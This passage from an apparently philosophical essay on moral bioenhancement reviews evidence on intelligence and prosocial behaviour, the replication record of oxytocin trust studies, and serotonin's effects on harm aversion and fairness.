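Their practical advice is more convincing. They would drop the two labels and judge each treatment by how well it works, its other effects, whether it will lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it raises the risk that someone will create or use destructive technology. A treatment that sharpened reasoning and also reduced impulsive violence might not need to be paired with a moral enhancement, while a drug that improved only memory might need to be. A blanket condition on all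 cognitive enhancement therefore seems crude, but a condition on particular treatments could meet all of these criteria.

### Cooperating when it pays

Researchers can measure whether intelligent people behave better. Proto and colleagues ran experiments with 792 university students. In the main experiment, they gave the students an intelligence test, then called them back two days later in a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group without saying how they had sorted them. Members of each group played a prisoner's dilemma with one another for real money. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points. If both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, and when the match ended the players moved on to someone new.

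The two groups cooperated about equally at the start. By the end of the session, the higher-scoring group was cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%.

The payoffs help explain why. A match lasted four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. If one defected in the first round and the partner responded by defecting for good, the first defector could expect 50 points in that round and 25 in each of three more, for a total of 125. He would gain two points in the first round but end up 67 points worse off overall. The lower-scoring players broke off mutual cooperation more often, which Proto and colleagues attributed to goal neglect. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, they found no significant difference between the groups once players had learned to coordinate.

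Proto and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with only a 50% chance of another round. By the same calculation, the advantage of lasting cooperation falls from 67 points to 21, while the expected loss from trying it with a partner who always defects stays at 13. Cooperation was now low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. They concluded that the more intelligent subjects "are not unconditional cooperators". Afterwards the researchers asked some players whether they had cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers.

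The experiment seems to show that smarter people get better at seeing which choices earn them more, with no sign that they care more about their partners. A player who cared only about money would have behaved in much the same way. This improvement is still valuable, because a population that gave up fewer profitable agreements might fight fewer pointless wars. But it offers little protection from someone who wants to end the world, because he doesn't care about the future gains from cooperating.

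Enhancing only some people could also affect cooperation if everybody knows who they are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence and found that this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower intelligence. In another game, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the payoffs were fairly equal, but gave way when the payoffs were more unequal.

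### Giving, voting and crime

Situations where kindness brings no reward are a better test of whether someone cares about others. In the dictator game, one player divides money with a stranger who can't respond. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, used a test to separate reflective players from impulsive ones. In the standard version of the game, the reflective players were more selfish.

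*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists nine laboratory studies of intelligence and giving. More intelligent people gave less in four of the studies and more in three, and the other two found no link. It would be hard to base a policy on such mixed results.

Elinder and Erixson then studied behaviour outside the laboratory, and their results are the best evidence for Harris's side. Sweden used to test the intelligence of nearly all its young men when they enlisted for military service. Elinder and Erixson matched the scores of 1.2 million people with records of what they did decades later. They also compared twins within 5,890 pairs to remove the influence of a shared upbringing. The table gives the increase in the probability of each behaviour for one standard deviation of extra intelligence, about 15 IQ points.

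| Behaviour | Whole sample | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives almost the same figures for the whole sample in the published version and describes intelligence as having a "direct and profound impact" on such behaviour. Differences in income, education and family situation explain little of the link. In a subsample of about 600 people, those who were more intelligent also described themselves as more altruistic, so the link isn't limited to these three acts.

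The acts are modest. People counted as giving to charity if they made at least one gift of about $20 in four years, and the vote was in a European Parliament election in which fewer than half of Swedes took part. Elinder and Erixson say they don't regard any of the three behaviours as solely, or even mainly, prosocial.

The link between intelligence and generosity is also a correlation, and comparing twins only partly rules out other explanations. Elinder and Erixson counted people as twins if they had the same parents and were born in the same quarter of a year, which doesn't separate identical twins from fraternal ones. Fraternal twins differ in many genes, and some of those could affect both intelligence and generosity. The drop from 30% to 11% for voting shows how much of a correlation can come from family background. A clever child also spends decades being clever, with the schooling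 and friends that come with it, and a pill taken at 35 wouldn't provide those earlier experiences.

None of these researchers raised anyone's intelligence and observed the effect. Elinder and Erixson cite the closest study in this literature, in which James followed elderly Americans and found that cognitive decline predicted lower giving. The study tracks changes within the same person, but people whose minds are failing may also struggle to manage their money, so the fall in giving needn't mean that they care less.

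Crime is closer to what Persson and Savulescu worry about. Researchers have consistently found that people with lower cognitive ability are more likely to be violent. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, examined the link in 700,514 Swedish men, using tests taken at 18 and convictions for violent crime up to 2009. They noted that people often assume low ability causes the violence, because the link survives adjustment for factors such as childhood social class. But social and economic differences are hard to measure, so the adjustments may miss a lot. Convictions also leave out offenders clever enough to avoid conviction. And even if greater intelligence made men less likely to fight outside pubs, we could infer little about its effect on someone who would spend two years growing a virus.

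Suppose the link is entirely causal, and that each standard deviation of intelligence makes a person 26% less willing to cause a catastrophe, a generous assumption that borrows the twin figure for charity. A treatment worth three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would then reduce willingness by about 60%. The risk would still rise if the treatment multiplied the number of people capable of causing a catastrophe by more than two and a half. If the work required an IQ of 145, about one person in 740 could manage it today, and half of all people could after everyone had the treatment. They would also need training and equipment, so the real increase would be smaller than 370-fold, but motives would still have to improve enormously to offset it.

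### Does moral enhancement need cognitive enhancement first?

Greater intelligence could also improve motives indirectly, by helping scientists discover how to change them. Fenton made this point against Persson and Savulescu in 2010. She described a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" dilemma in which continuing scientific research may give murderous people better weapons, but stopping it means losing the biological treatment that was supposed to make them harmless. She added that faster science becomes more attractive if the danger is already serious enough to make moral enhancement urgent.

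Fenton described cognitive enhancement as likely to be a prerequisite for moral enhancement, but her argument supports only the weaker claim that enhanced scientists would probably develop a moral treatment sooner. Unenhanced scientists developed vaccines and antidepressants, and they might eventually develop a moral treatment too. She also notes that people have made moral progress without biological help, for example through the international human rights movement, so a pause in enhancement research wouldn't stop moral progress.

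Even so, her argument is a serious problem for sequencing, because the people who could end the wait soonest would also have to wait.

### Gordon and Ragonese's two stages

Gordon and Ragonese try to solve this by changing who receives enhancement first. They want a policy that takes the danger of mass destruction seriously, accounts for the harm of delaying cognitive progress, and doesn't delay moral enhancement unnecessarily.

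In the first stage, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement can have cognitive enhancement. Psychologists profile the candidates beforehand for signs that they might want to destroy humanity, not for ordinary flaws like vanity or greed.

The second stage begins if and only if the researchers produce a safe and effective moral treatment. Anyone may then take it, and the authorities encourage people to do so. Nobody has to, because Gordon and Ragonese think that forced medical treatment violates bodily autonomy. Cognitive enhancement also becomes available, but only to people who have already accepted the moral treatment. Gordon and Ragonese expect this condition to attract some people who would otherwise have had no interest in moral enhancement.

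One worry is that an enhanced researcher might turn out to be murderous. Gordon and Ragonese answer that such people are already very rare, that a small, selected group is unlikely to contain one, and that profiling reduces the chance further. A small group also makes wrongful rejections more manageable. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of harmless people, it would turn away about ten of 1,000 scientists, which would be manageable for a research programme, but 80 million of eight billion people. It would be harder to make sure that the test catches dangerous people, since psychologists would have hardly any real cases to check it against.

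The treatment could also leak to the public. Gordon and Ragonese accept this, but think that having no moral enhancement is more dangerous. A leak seems quite likely if the treatment is a pill, since students already take methylphenidate for exams. A treatment that required brain surgery would be much easier to control.

They consider two more objections. The first is that scientific discoveries usually come from teams, so making individuals smarter might not achieve much. They reply that teams divide work by individual expertise, and that better memory and concentration also help people check each other's contributions. The second is that enhanced people might gain too much power. They can't rule this out, but they point out that the first group would be small and that any volunteer could later have the moral treatment.

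The proposal combines three of the policies that people confuse in this debate. It applies screening to the researchers, and it applies sequencing to the public until the moral treatment exists and bundling afterwards. If the moral treatment never arrives, members of the public never get cognitive enhancement, no matter how decent or ill they are. Gordon and Ragonese acknowledge this drawback, but say they see no way to remove it entirely without exposing everyone to the danger they set out to avoid.

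It is hard to see why the first stage should stop at moral-enhancement researchers, though. They get the treatment because they are few, carefully profiled and doing valuable work. A thousand researchers working on cancer, or on vaccines against engineered viruses, would be no more dangerous if they passed the same profiling. The vaccine researchers might reduce the risk of catastrophe sooner, because they wouldn't have to persuade anyone to take a moral treatment. Gordon and Ragonese can reply that every extra group adds some risk and makes a leak more likely. That is a reason to limit how many people get the treatment, but it doesn't require all of them to work on moral enhancement.

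## Oxytocin and its effects on trust and group loyalty

Gordon and Ragonese's plan depends on a safe and effective moral treatment. For some years the favourite candidate was oxytocin, a hormone popularly nicknamed the "love hormone" and "liquid trust". *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) cites proposals to use it in couples therapy, including one by Savulescu and Anders Sandberg in 2008.

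### The hormone and the spray

The hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, makes oxytocin and releases it into the brain and the blood. The hormone helps the womb contract during labour and lets milk flow during breastfeeding. Interest in its social effects began with animal studies. In 1979 Pedersen and Prange reported that virgin rats started to mother pups after an injection of oxytocin into the brain, provided they had first been given oestrogen. Female prairie voles normally bond with a male after mating, but when researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, they came to prefer a particular male without mating.

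Even the animal evidence is mixed. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, point out that the dose in the rat experiment was more oxytocin than a rat's whole brain contains. Mice bred to have no oxytocin can't feed their young, but otherwise seem to mother them normally.

Researchers give oxytocin as a nasal spray because they can't inject it into the brains of healthy students. The usual dose is 24 international units, or about 40 micrograms, which is close to the total amount in a human pituitary gland. A volunteer typically sprays three puffs into each nostril and waits about 45 minutes before the experiment starts.

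Nobody knows how much of the sprayed oxytocin reaches the brain. Leng and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.002% of the dose gets into the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. For a 40-microgram dose, that is less than a billionth of a gram. By their count, only one study has measured how the spray affects oxytocin levels in this fluid in humans. It found no rise after 45 or 60 minutes, though levels were 64% higher in three people measured at 75 minutes. Nave and colleagues criticize that study for having only one person in its control group. If the measurements are right, most experimenters test their volunteers before oxytocin levels in this fluid have risen.

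Much more nasal oxytocin enters the blood than the brain, raising blood levels far above normal. Many organs have oxytocin receptors, so a volunteer who behaves differently might be reacting to a change in his body, such as a shift in appetite or stress. This might not matter for a moral treatment if the drug still made people kinder, but uneven delivery would. Maternity hospitals once used nasal oxytocin to bring on labour, but stopped because the amount absorbed was so erratic.

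### The trust game and the 2005 result

Most of the research on oxytocin and trust uses a game for two strangers, an investor and a trustee. Each starts with 12 units of money, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. The investor can send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenter triples whatever he sends. The trustee then returns as much as he likes.

Suppose the investor sends 8 units and keeps 4. The trustee then has his original 12 plus 24, or 36. If he returns 16, both men finish with 20, more than the 12 each would have had if the investor had sent nothing. If he returns nothing, he finishes with 36 and the investor with 4. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

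In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported in *Nature* that oxytocin increased trust in this game. They gave male students either 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo. Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 sent all 12 of their monetary units, compared with 6 of the 29 on placebo, and the oxytocin group sent 17% more on average. Other students played a version in which chance rather than a trustee determined how much they got back. Oxytocin had no significant effect in that version, so the researchers concluded that it made people more trusting and not just more willing to gamble.

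The paper became the most cited ever published on oxytocin, but its statistics were weak. As Leng and colleagues explain, the main difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the direction the researchers expected. The reasoning about gambling also had a gap, because a significant effect in one game and a non-significant effect in another don't show that the two effects differ. Statisticians who compared the two effects directly found no significant difference.

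### Attempts to repeat it

Eight years after the original experiment, *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I* (McCullough, 2013) found only five further experiments that had tested the spray on behaviour in the trust game. By 2015, McCullough and his co-authors had counted six failures to replicate the result. Across seven studies, they estimated the effect of oxytocin at 0.077 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.124 to 0.278. The effect could easily be zero, and at best it was small.

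A laboratory in Belgium had meanwhile reported a far larger effect without using money. Its volunteers filled in a questionnaire about their sexual practices and fantasies and put it in an envelope. The experimenter promised not to look, but said they could seal the envelope and add tape if they liked. A taped envelope scored 1, a sealed one 2 and an open one 3. Men on oxytocin left their envelopes open much more often, and the difference was 2.29 standard deviations, which is unusually large for psychology.

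The same laboratory then tried twice to repeat its own result and failed both times (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015, *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*). The table gives the average envelope scores.

| Experiment | Men | Oxytocin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 2.53 | 1.23 |
| First repeat | 95 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| Second repeat | 61 | 2.06 | 2.14 |

In the first repeat, participants were asked for their opinions of the experimenter, including his three greatest flaws, instead of about sex as in the original experiment. The second repeat went back to questions about sex. Much of the difference in results may be because the experimenter in the original knew who had received oxytocin, and he may have treated those men differently without realizing it. In both repeats, the experimenter didn't know who had received it.

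Defenders of the 2005 result could still reasonably reply that oxytocin perhaps strengthens trust only in people one has met. The students in Kosfeld's experiment had been able to chat for a few minutes before playing, while participants in the later trust-game experiments had not. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. The team, which included Fehr, the original paper's senior author, registered its hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Some of the men sat around a table in groups of eight before the game, and the rest never met.

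Men who hadn't met anyone sent about 8.3 units on placebo and 0.5 more on oxytocin, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who had met, the men on oxytocin sent about 0.1 units less than those on placebo. A model with no oxytocin effect fitted the data 10 to 20 times better than one with a general effect. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

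### How small samples produced a large reputation

Published studies can exaggerate oxytocin's effects without anyone having cheated. Suppose that the true effect is 0.077 standard deviations, the pooled estimate from 2015, and that many laboratories each test 29 people on oxytocin and 29 on placebo. Fewer than one in ten will get a significant result, even on a one-tailed test. With groups of that size, a significant difference has to be at least about 0.44 standard deviations, almost six times the true effect, so every significant result will be an overestimate. If only the laboratories with significant results publish, readers will see sizeable effects and no failures.

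Lane and colleagues did a similar calculation for their envelope task. They would have needed 1,442 men to reliably detect an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, the largest their two repeats allowed. Their original study of 60 men had an 11% chance of detecting an effect that size.

Researchers can also analyse the same data in several ways and emphasize whichever result looks best. Leng and colleagues show how this happened with a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of faces. In a 2007 study, 30 volunteers got about 27 of 36 answers right after oxytocin and about 26 after placebo, and the paper's title stated that oxytocin improves "mind-reading". A later study of 80 people found no overall effect, but its abstract highlighted a slight advantage for oxytocin in the first of two sessions, which disappeared in the second.

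Researchers kept citing the early papers heavily even after attempts to replicate them failed. The twenty studies of nasal oxytocin that other researchers in the field cited most in 2020 had all come out by the end of 2013. A philosopher who read the standard references on moral enhancement at that point would have been much more optimistic than the evidence justified.

### Distrustful men

Declerck and colleagues did find a difference they hadn't predicted. Among men who scored low on a trust questionnaire and never met the other players, those on oxytocin sent 1.3 units more than those on placebo, who sent 7. Subgroup searches often produce such findings by chance, and the researchers said this one needed confirmation.

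In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) tested this preregistered hypothesis on 359 distrustful men, who played an anonymous trust game. Men given oxytocin sent about 15% more money than those who were not, and 16.9% more when the researchers added 219 distrustful men from an earlier experiment. The study appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026. Fehr, a co-author, suggests in the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* that the hormone may make men expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. Neither explanation has been tested yet, and no one knows whether the result holds for women.

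Kroll, Schruers and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against an effect of oxytocin on trust in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*. They tested 211 people, also with a plan that reviewers had accepted in advance, and then added data from 321 of Declerck's participants. In the combined data, any effect was too small to interest most laboratories. They found no stronger effect in people who were less trusting to begin with.

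Both results could be correct. According to a reviewer of the plan at Peer Community In, Kroll's participants talked in small groups during the experiment, while Vogt's were anonymous. In Declerck's data, too, the benefit for distrustful men disappeared once they had met the others, and those on oxytocin sent about 0.7 units less. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck and colleagues suggest that sitting around a table filling in questionnaires may have made the men feel less connected. That is plausible, but an effect that disappears after a few minutes together wouldn't last long outside a laboratory.

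My best reading is that the effect is real but modest, and found in a limited group of men. Calling it real depends on accepting a single confirmatory trial, from a team that includes one of the 2005 paper's authors.

### Favouring one's own group

Other experiments suggested that oxytocin might make people nicer only to their own group. Researchers call this parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's group, possibly at outsiders' expense. A treatment meant to improve people's morals could be worse than no treatment if it had this effect, because wars and massacres depend on group loyalty.

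Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported the best-known result on oxytocin and group loyalty in *Science* in 2010. In their first experiment, 49 men took oxytocin or a placebo and played in groups of three, each against a rival group. Each man had ten euros, which he could keep or divide between two pools. Each euro in the first pool paid fifty cents to every member of his group, including him, so he lost fifty cents by contributing it. The second pool did the same but also took fifty cents from each rival. Men given oxytocin contributed more to the pool that only helped their own group, but no more to the one that also harmed the rivals. In further experiments, men given oxytocin were more willing to refuse to cooperate with a rival group when cooperating would have left their own group vulnerable.

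De Dreu's team followed this in 2011 with experiments on Dutch men. In one, the men said whether they would sacrifice one named person to save five others. Those on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with a German or Arab name. The effect seemed to come more from favouring the Dutch than from hostility to Germans or Arabs.

Shaul Shalvi and De Dreu then studied lying in a 2014 experiment. Sixty men privately predicted the results of ten coin tosses, reported how many they had got right, and shared the winnings with two other members of their group. The chance of getting nine or ten right is about 1%, but 23% of the men on placebo claimed to have done so, compared with 53% of those on oxytocin. When the money went only to the man himself, oxytocin made no difference.

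These samples are about as small as those behind the original claims about trust, so the results deserve the same suspicion. Several later experiments nearly repeat the earlier ones, and *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* (Gedeon, Parry and Völlm, 2019) summarizes three. In one, 194 men and women chose between the same kinds of pool as in 2010. People on placebo gave more to their own group when a demanding mental task had tired them, while people on oxytocin gave to their group whether or not they were tired. In another, with 150 men, oxytocin increased favouritism in those who relied on intuition but decreased it in those who were more reflective. In the third, which used coin tosses with 120 men, oxytocin reduced honesty only when they were competing.

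None of these experiments is a clean replication, because each found an effect that depended on some further condition, and a researcher who tries enough conditions will eventually find an effect by chance. Neither the favouritism nor the lying seems to have been tested as rigorously as in Declerck's study, which had hundreds of participants and a plan fixed in advance. Critics of moral bioenhancement who cite these experiments as proof that oxytocin breeds tribalism make the same mistake as enthusiasts who cited Kosfeld. The danger is worth taking seriously, but it is still a hypothesis.

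### Weeks of treatment

Nearly all these experiments tested a single dose over an hour or two, but a moral treatment would have to keep working for years. The closest evidence comes from autism trials in which people took the spray daily for weeks. Autism is not a moral failing, and the trials measured how easily people communicate and interact, not how much they care about others. Still, if repeated doses had lasting social effects, these trials should have had a good chance of detecting them.

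The largest trial that Leng and colleagues describe gave oxytocin or placebo to 250 children and adolescents for 24 weeks and found no benefit on any measure. *The Effect of Intranasal Oxytocin on Social Interaction in Adults and Children* (Fang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combined twelve other trials, with 733 participants in total and treatment lasting from four days to twelve weeks. The average effect on social functioning was 0.05 standard deviations, and zero was well inside the confidence interval.

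Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Optimal dose of oxytocin to improve social impairments and repetitive behaviors*, also found no significant effect overall in twelve trials. They did find an improvement of 1.13 standard deviations in people who took 48 units a day, and they suggest that higher doses may work better, but I doubt it.

The trials that gave 24 units twice a day had between 19 and 41 participants. A trial of 87 children tested a higher dose, 32 units twice a day for twelve weeks, and social difficulties fell by 15.7 points on oxytocin and 16.5 on placebo. Fang and colleagues also include a trial of 48 units a day in 103 men, who did no better on oxytocin either. Zhang and colleagues left that trial out because it used a different scale.

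Daily oxytocin use has had little visible effect on couples. In a 2025 trial of 80 couples, *Intranasal Oxytocin and Physical Intimacy for Dermatological Wound Healing and Neuroendocrine Stress*, researchers asked some couples to practise positive interactions at home, and oxytocin didn't make them do so more often.

The most relevant patients for moral bioenhancement are people who repeatedly harm others without remorse, but there is almost no evidence on how oxytocin affects them. In their review, Gedeon and colleagues found only two studies of oxytocin in antisocial personality disorder. In one, 22 patients became better at recognizing fearful and happy faces. The other measured aggression in six men and found few differences between oxytocin and placebo. Gedeon and colleagues also found an increase in violent inclinations towards partners among studies of healthy people.

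### Trust is not a moral motive

Even a spray that reliably made everyone more trusting might not improve anyone's motives. An investor who sends 12 units may do so because they expect to get more back. Trust can also lead a widow to hand her savings to a swindler, or let two terrorists work together without fear of betrayal. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment in which investors learned that about half the time their trustees had returned nothing. Those on placebo then sent less, while those on oxytocin sent as much as before, which could be generous or foolish depending on the trustee.

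The trustee's decision is closer to a moral one, because he gains nothing by returning money to a stranger he will never meet. In *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021) repeated Kosfeld's game with 192 men. Investors on oxytocin sent somewhat more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Trustees on oxytocin returned 7.6 units on average and those on placebo returned 8.6, so there was no sign that the hormone made them fairer.

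Oxytocin may affect generosity differently in different people. In *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, Dolan (2026) reports a trial in which a dose of oxytocin increased donations by men who had suffered more adversity as children. Requiring everyone to take such a drug would make some people less generous.

Distrust can still be a moral problem. A man who wrongly suspects every stranger of cheating him may treat them badly, and on Douglas's definition, easing his suspicion could improve his motives overall. Vogt's result gives some reason to think that oxytocin might help him, at least for an hour or so, but no reason to think that it would restrain someone who wants to kill millions. A 15% change in how much money men send to strangers is tiny compared with the hundredfold reductions in willingness that would make a real difference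 to that risk. Before a doctor could offer the spray even to the suspicious man, someone would have to show that it still works after months of use and that he treats people better when he takes it.

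## Serotonin, harm aversion and fairness

Serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, has also interested philosophers looking for a treatment that would make people more moral. Millions of people already take drugs that increase its activity, mostly for depression. In a few experiments, one of these drugs made volunteers less willing to harm other people, but philosophers disagree about whether that is a moral improvement.

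### Raising and lowering serotonin

The brain's serotonin system starts in the raphe nuclei, small clusters of cells in the brainstem, and reaches almost all of the forebrain. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) links it to impulsiveness, anxiety and the weighing of costs and rewards. A drug that acts on the whole system is therefore unlikely to change only moral behaviour.

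A nerve cell that releases serotonin into the gap between itself and the next cell normally takes much of the serotonin back. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, blocks this reuptake, so the serotonin stays in the gap and acts for longer. Drugs that work this way are called selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, or SSRIs.

Researchers can also lower serotonin for a few hours. The body makes it from tryptophan, an amino acid that people can get only from food. In acute tryptophan depletion, volunteers eat little protein and then drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, which leaves the brain with less tryptophan to make serotonin.

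### Unfair offers

The first of the experiments that philosophers argue about used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the division, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. If the proposer offers £2 out of £10, the responder can take the £2 or give it up to stop the proposer from getting £8. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that people often reject offers below about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

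In 2008 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues lowered serotonin in 20 volunteers and had them play as responders. *Retaliation for unfairness* (Bownds, 2008) reports that the volunteers became more likely to reject offers of 30% and 20%, which the researchers classed as unfair and very unfair. According to a news report reprinted on the website of NATAP, an American health charity, they rejected about 65% of very unfair offers on placebo and more than 80% with lowered serotonin. Lowering serotonin didn't change their mood or their opinion of how fair the offers were.

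So the volunteers reacted more strongly to unfairness, though they didn't see more of it than before. That could mean they cared more about fairness or had become more vindictive, because rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing and also punishes the proposer. Crockett, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues later tried to separate the two motives with brain scans in *Serotonin modulates striatal responses to fairness and retaliation in humans*. Depletion weakened the response to fair offers in one reward-related region and strengthened the response in another when people rejected unfair ones. This fits vindictiveness better, although inferring a motive from activity in a brain region is always uncertain.

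### The footbridge and a dose of citalopram

If lowering serotonin makes people more retaliatory, raising it might make them gentler. Crockett, Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2010) tested this with citalopram in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*. They gave volunteers the ultimatum game and moral dilemmas based on two well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you switch it to another track, where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people are much less willing to approve of the push.

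The study had 24 healthy volunteers, according to a summary by NEJM, the American medical publisher. On separate occasions, each took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, a drug that acts on another brain chemical, noradrenaline. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which. On citalopram, volunteers were less likely to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. They also rejected fewer unfair offers, whereas serotonin depletion had increased rejections in 2008.

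Atomoxetine improved the volunteers' performance on tasks that required sustained attention, but it didn't significantly change their moral judgements or how they played the game. This is weak evidence against the idea that sharper thinking improves motives by itself, because the study gave only 24 people a single dose each.

The researchers also divided the volunteers by their scores on an empathy questionnaire. Citalopram strongly affected moral judgement in those with high scores and had almost no effect in those with low scores. If the groups were equal in size, each had only a dozen people, so this finding could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it matters a great deal, because a moral treatment that works only on people who already feel for others would not help the people who most need it.

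### Money for electric shocks

The harm in the dilemma experiment was hypothetical. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, therefore had people make decisions that could cause real pain. Eighty-nine healthy volunteers took 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. In a parallel study, 86 took a placebo or 150 milligrams of levodopa, which raises levels of the brain chemical dopamine.

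The researchers adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each volunteer found it mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more shocks for more money and fewer shocks for less money. The volunteer always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and the researchers carried it out.

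To turn the choices into a measure of harm aversion, they used a model in which the value of switching from one option to the other is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion. This leaves out an adjustment for the fact that losses weigh more heavily than gains. A person with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for a profit. Setting ΔV to zero gives the price at which someone doesn't mind either way, which is κ/(1 − κ) units of money per shock. At a κ of 0.25, that is a third of a unit, and at 0.5 it is a whole one. The table shows the average prices.

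| Who gets the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| The stranger | 44p | 73p |

People on placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, which the researchers call hyperaltruism. Citalopram raised both amounts by about 70%. Over the whole experiment, people who took it chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than people on placebo, and 30 fewer for themselves. The drug didn't change how much pain they could stand.

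Citalopram doesn't seem to have made people care more about strangers relative to themselves. Volunteers weighed a stranger's pain 1.26 times as heavily as their own on placebo and 1.22 times as heavily on citalopram. The drug changed how they weighed pain against money. That could still be a moral gain, because a robber also trades someone else's pain for his own profit.

We can't tell from these prices whether citalopram made pain seem worse or money less attractive. If it had made people value money about 40% less without changing how they felt about pain, both prices would have risen by roughly the amounts in the table. The ultimatum game counts against this explanation, since responders who cared less about money should have rejected more unfair offers, but those on citalopram rejected fewer.

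Levodopa had a weaker effect. People who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo and, unlike the placebo group, didn't demand significantly more money to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. But when the researchers directly compared how levodopa and citalopram affected this hyperaltruism, the difference wasn't significant, so the results don't show that only levodopa reduces it. The 2005 oxytocin paper had a similar gap in its reasoning about gambling.

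### How serotonin might hold people back

Siegel and Crockett propose that serotonin links expecting something bad to holding back. People normally slow down or stop when a situation signals punishment, and modestly depleting serotonin removes this hesitation, even when the action has nothing to do with the punishment. People therefore seem to react to the unpleasant signal rather than work out the consequences of what they do.

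On this account, a vivid description of shoving a man to his death is such a signal. A reader with more serotonin recoils from it more strongly and says that the push is forbidden. Flipping a switch is less gruesome to imagine, which would explain why citalopram had no effect there. The idea resembles an older proposal by the psychologist James Blair that signs of distress in a victim normally trigger a reflex that stops an attack.

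If the account is right, people's answers to the dilemmas may be weaker evidence of their moral views than they appear. Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment in which researchers asked some people whether it was permissible to harm one person to save many, and others whether it was permissible not to. Negative emotions made people more likely to say no to either question. Citalopram might also make people more likely to say no, whatever the question.

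The shock experiment tested a simple version of this worry. Volunteers had to press a key to add shocks in some choices and to remove them in others. A drug that merely made people slower to act would have reduced the shocks only when adding them required a key press. Crockett and colleagues found that slower action couldn't explain their results, so citalopram seems to have changed what people chose as well as how readily they moved.

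The more recent paper *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition* reports an experiment with a drug that makes nerve cells release more serotonin instead of slowing its removal. Volunteers who took it became better at holding back, as the theory predicts, but also less sensitive to losses. This complicates the idea that serotonin holds people back by making bad outcomes seem worse, because that effect should have made them more sensitive to losses.

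### Harris and Chan's objection

In *Moral enhancement and pro-social behaviour* (2011), Sarah Chan and John Harris responded to Crockett's 2010 results by suggesting that serotonin may be a "moral de-enhancer", because it leads people to act on an immediate protective feeling instead of a judgement about what would be best. They argued that a moral agent needs some way to check whether what seems right to her really is right. Consulting the same feeling again doesn't provide that check, just as buying a second copy of a newspaper doesn't confirm a story in the first, a comparison they took from Wittgenstein.

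Their example was Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered the bomber on Flight 253. A stronger aversion to inflicting harm might have kept him in his seat, and everyone on board might have died. They made a similar point about global problems such as sustainability, where doing the right thing may require burdening people nearby to prevent greater harm to people far away. They also counted the ultimatum game results against citalopram, since people on the drug did less to uphold fairness.

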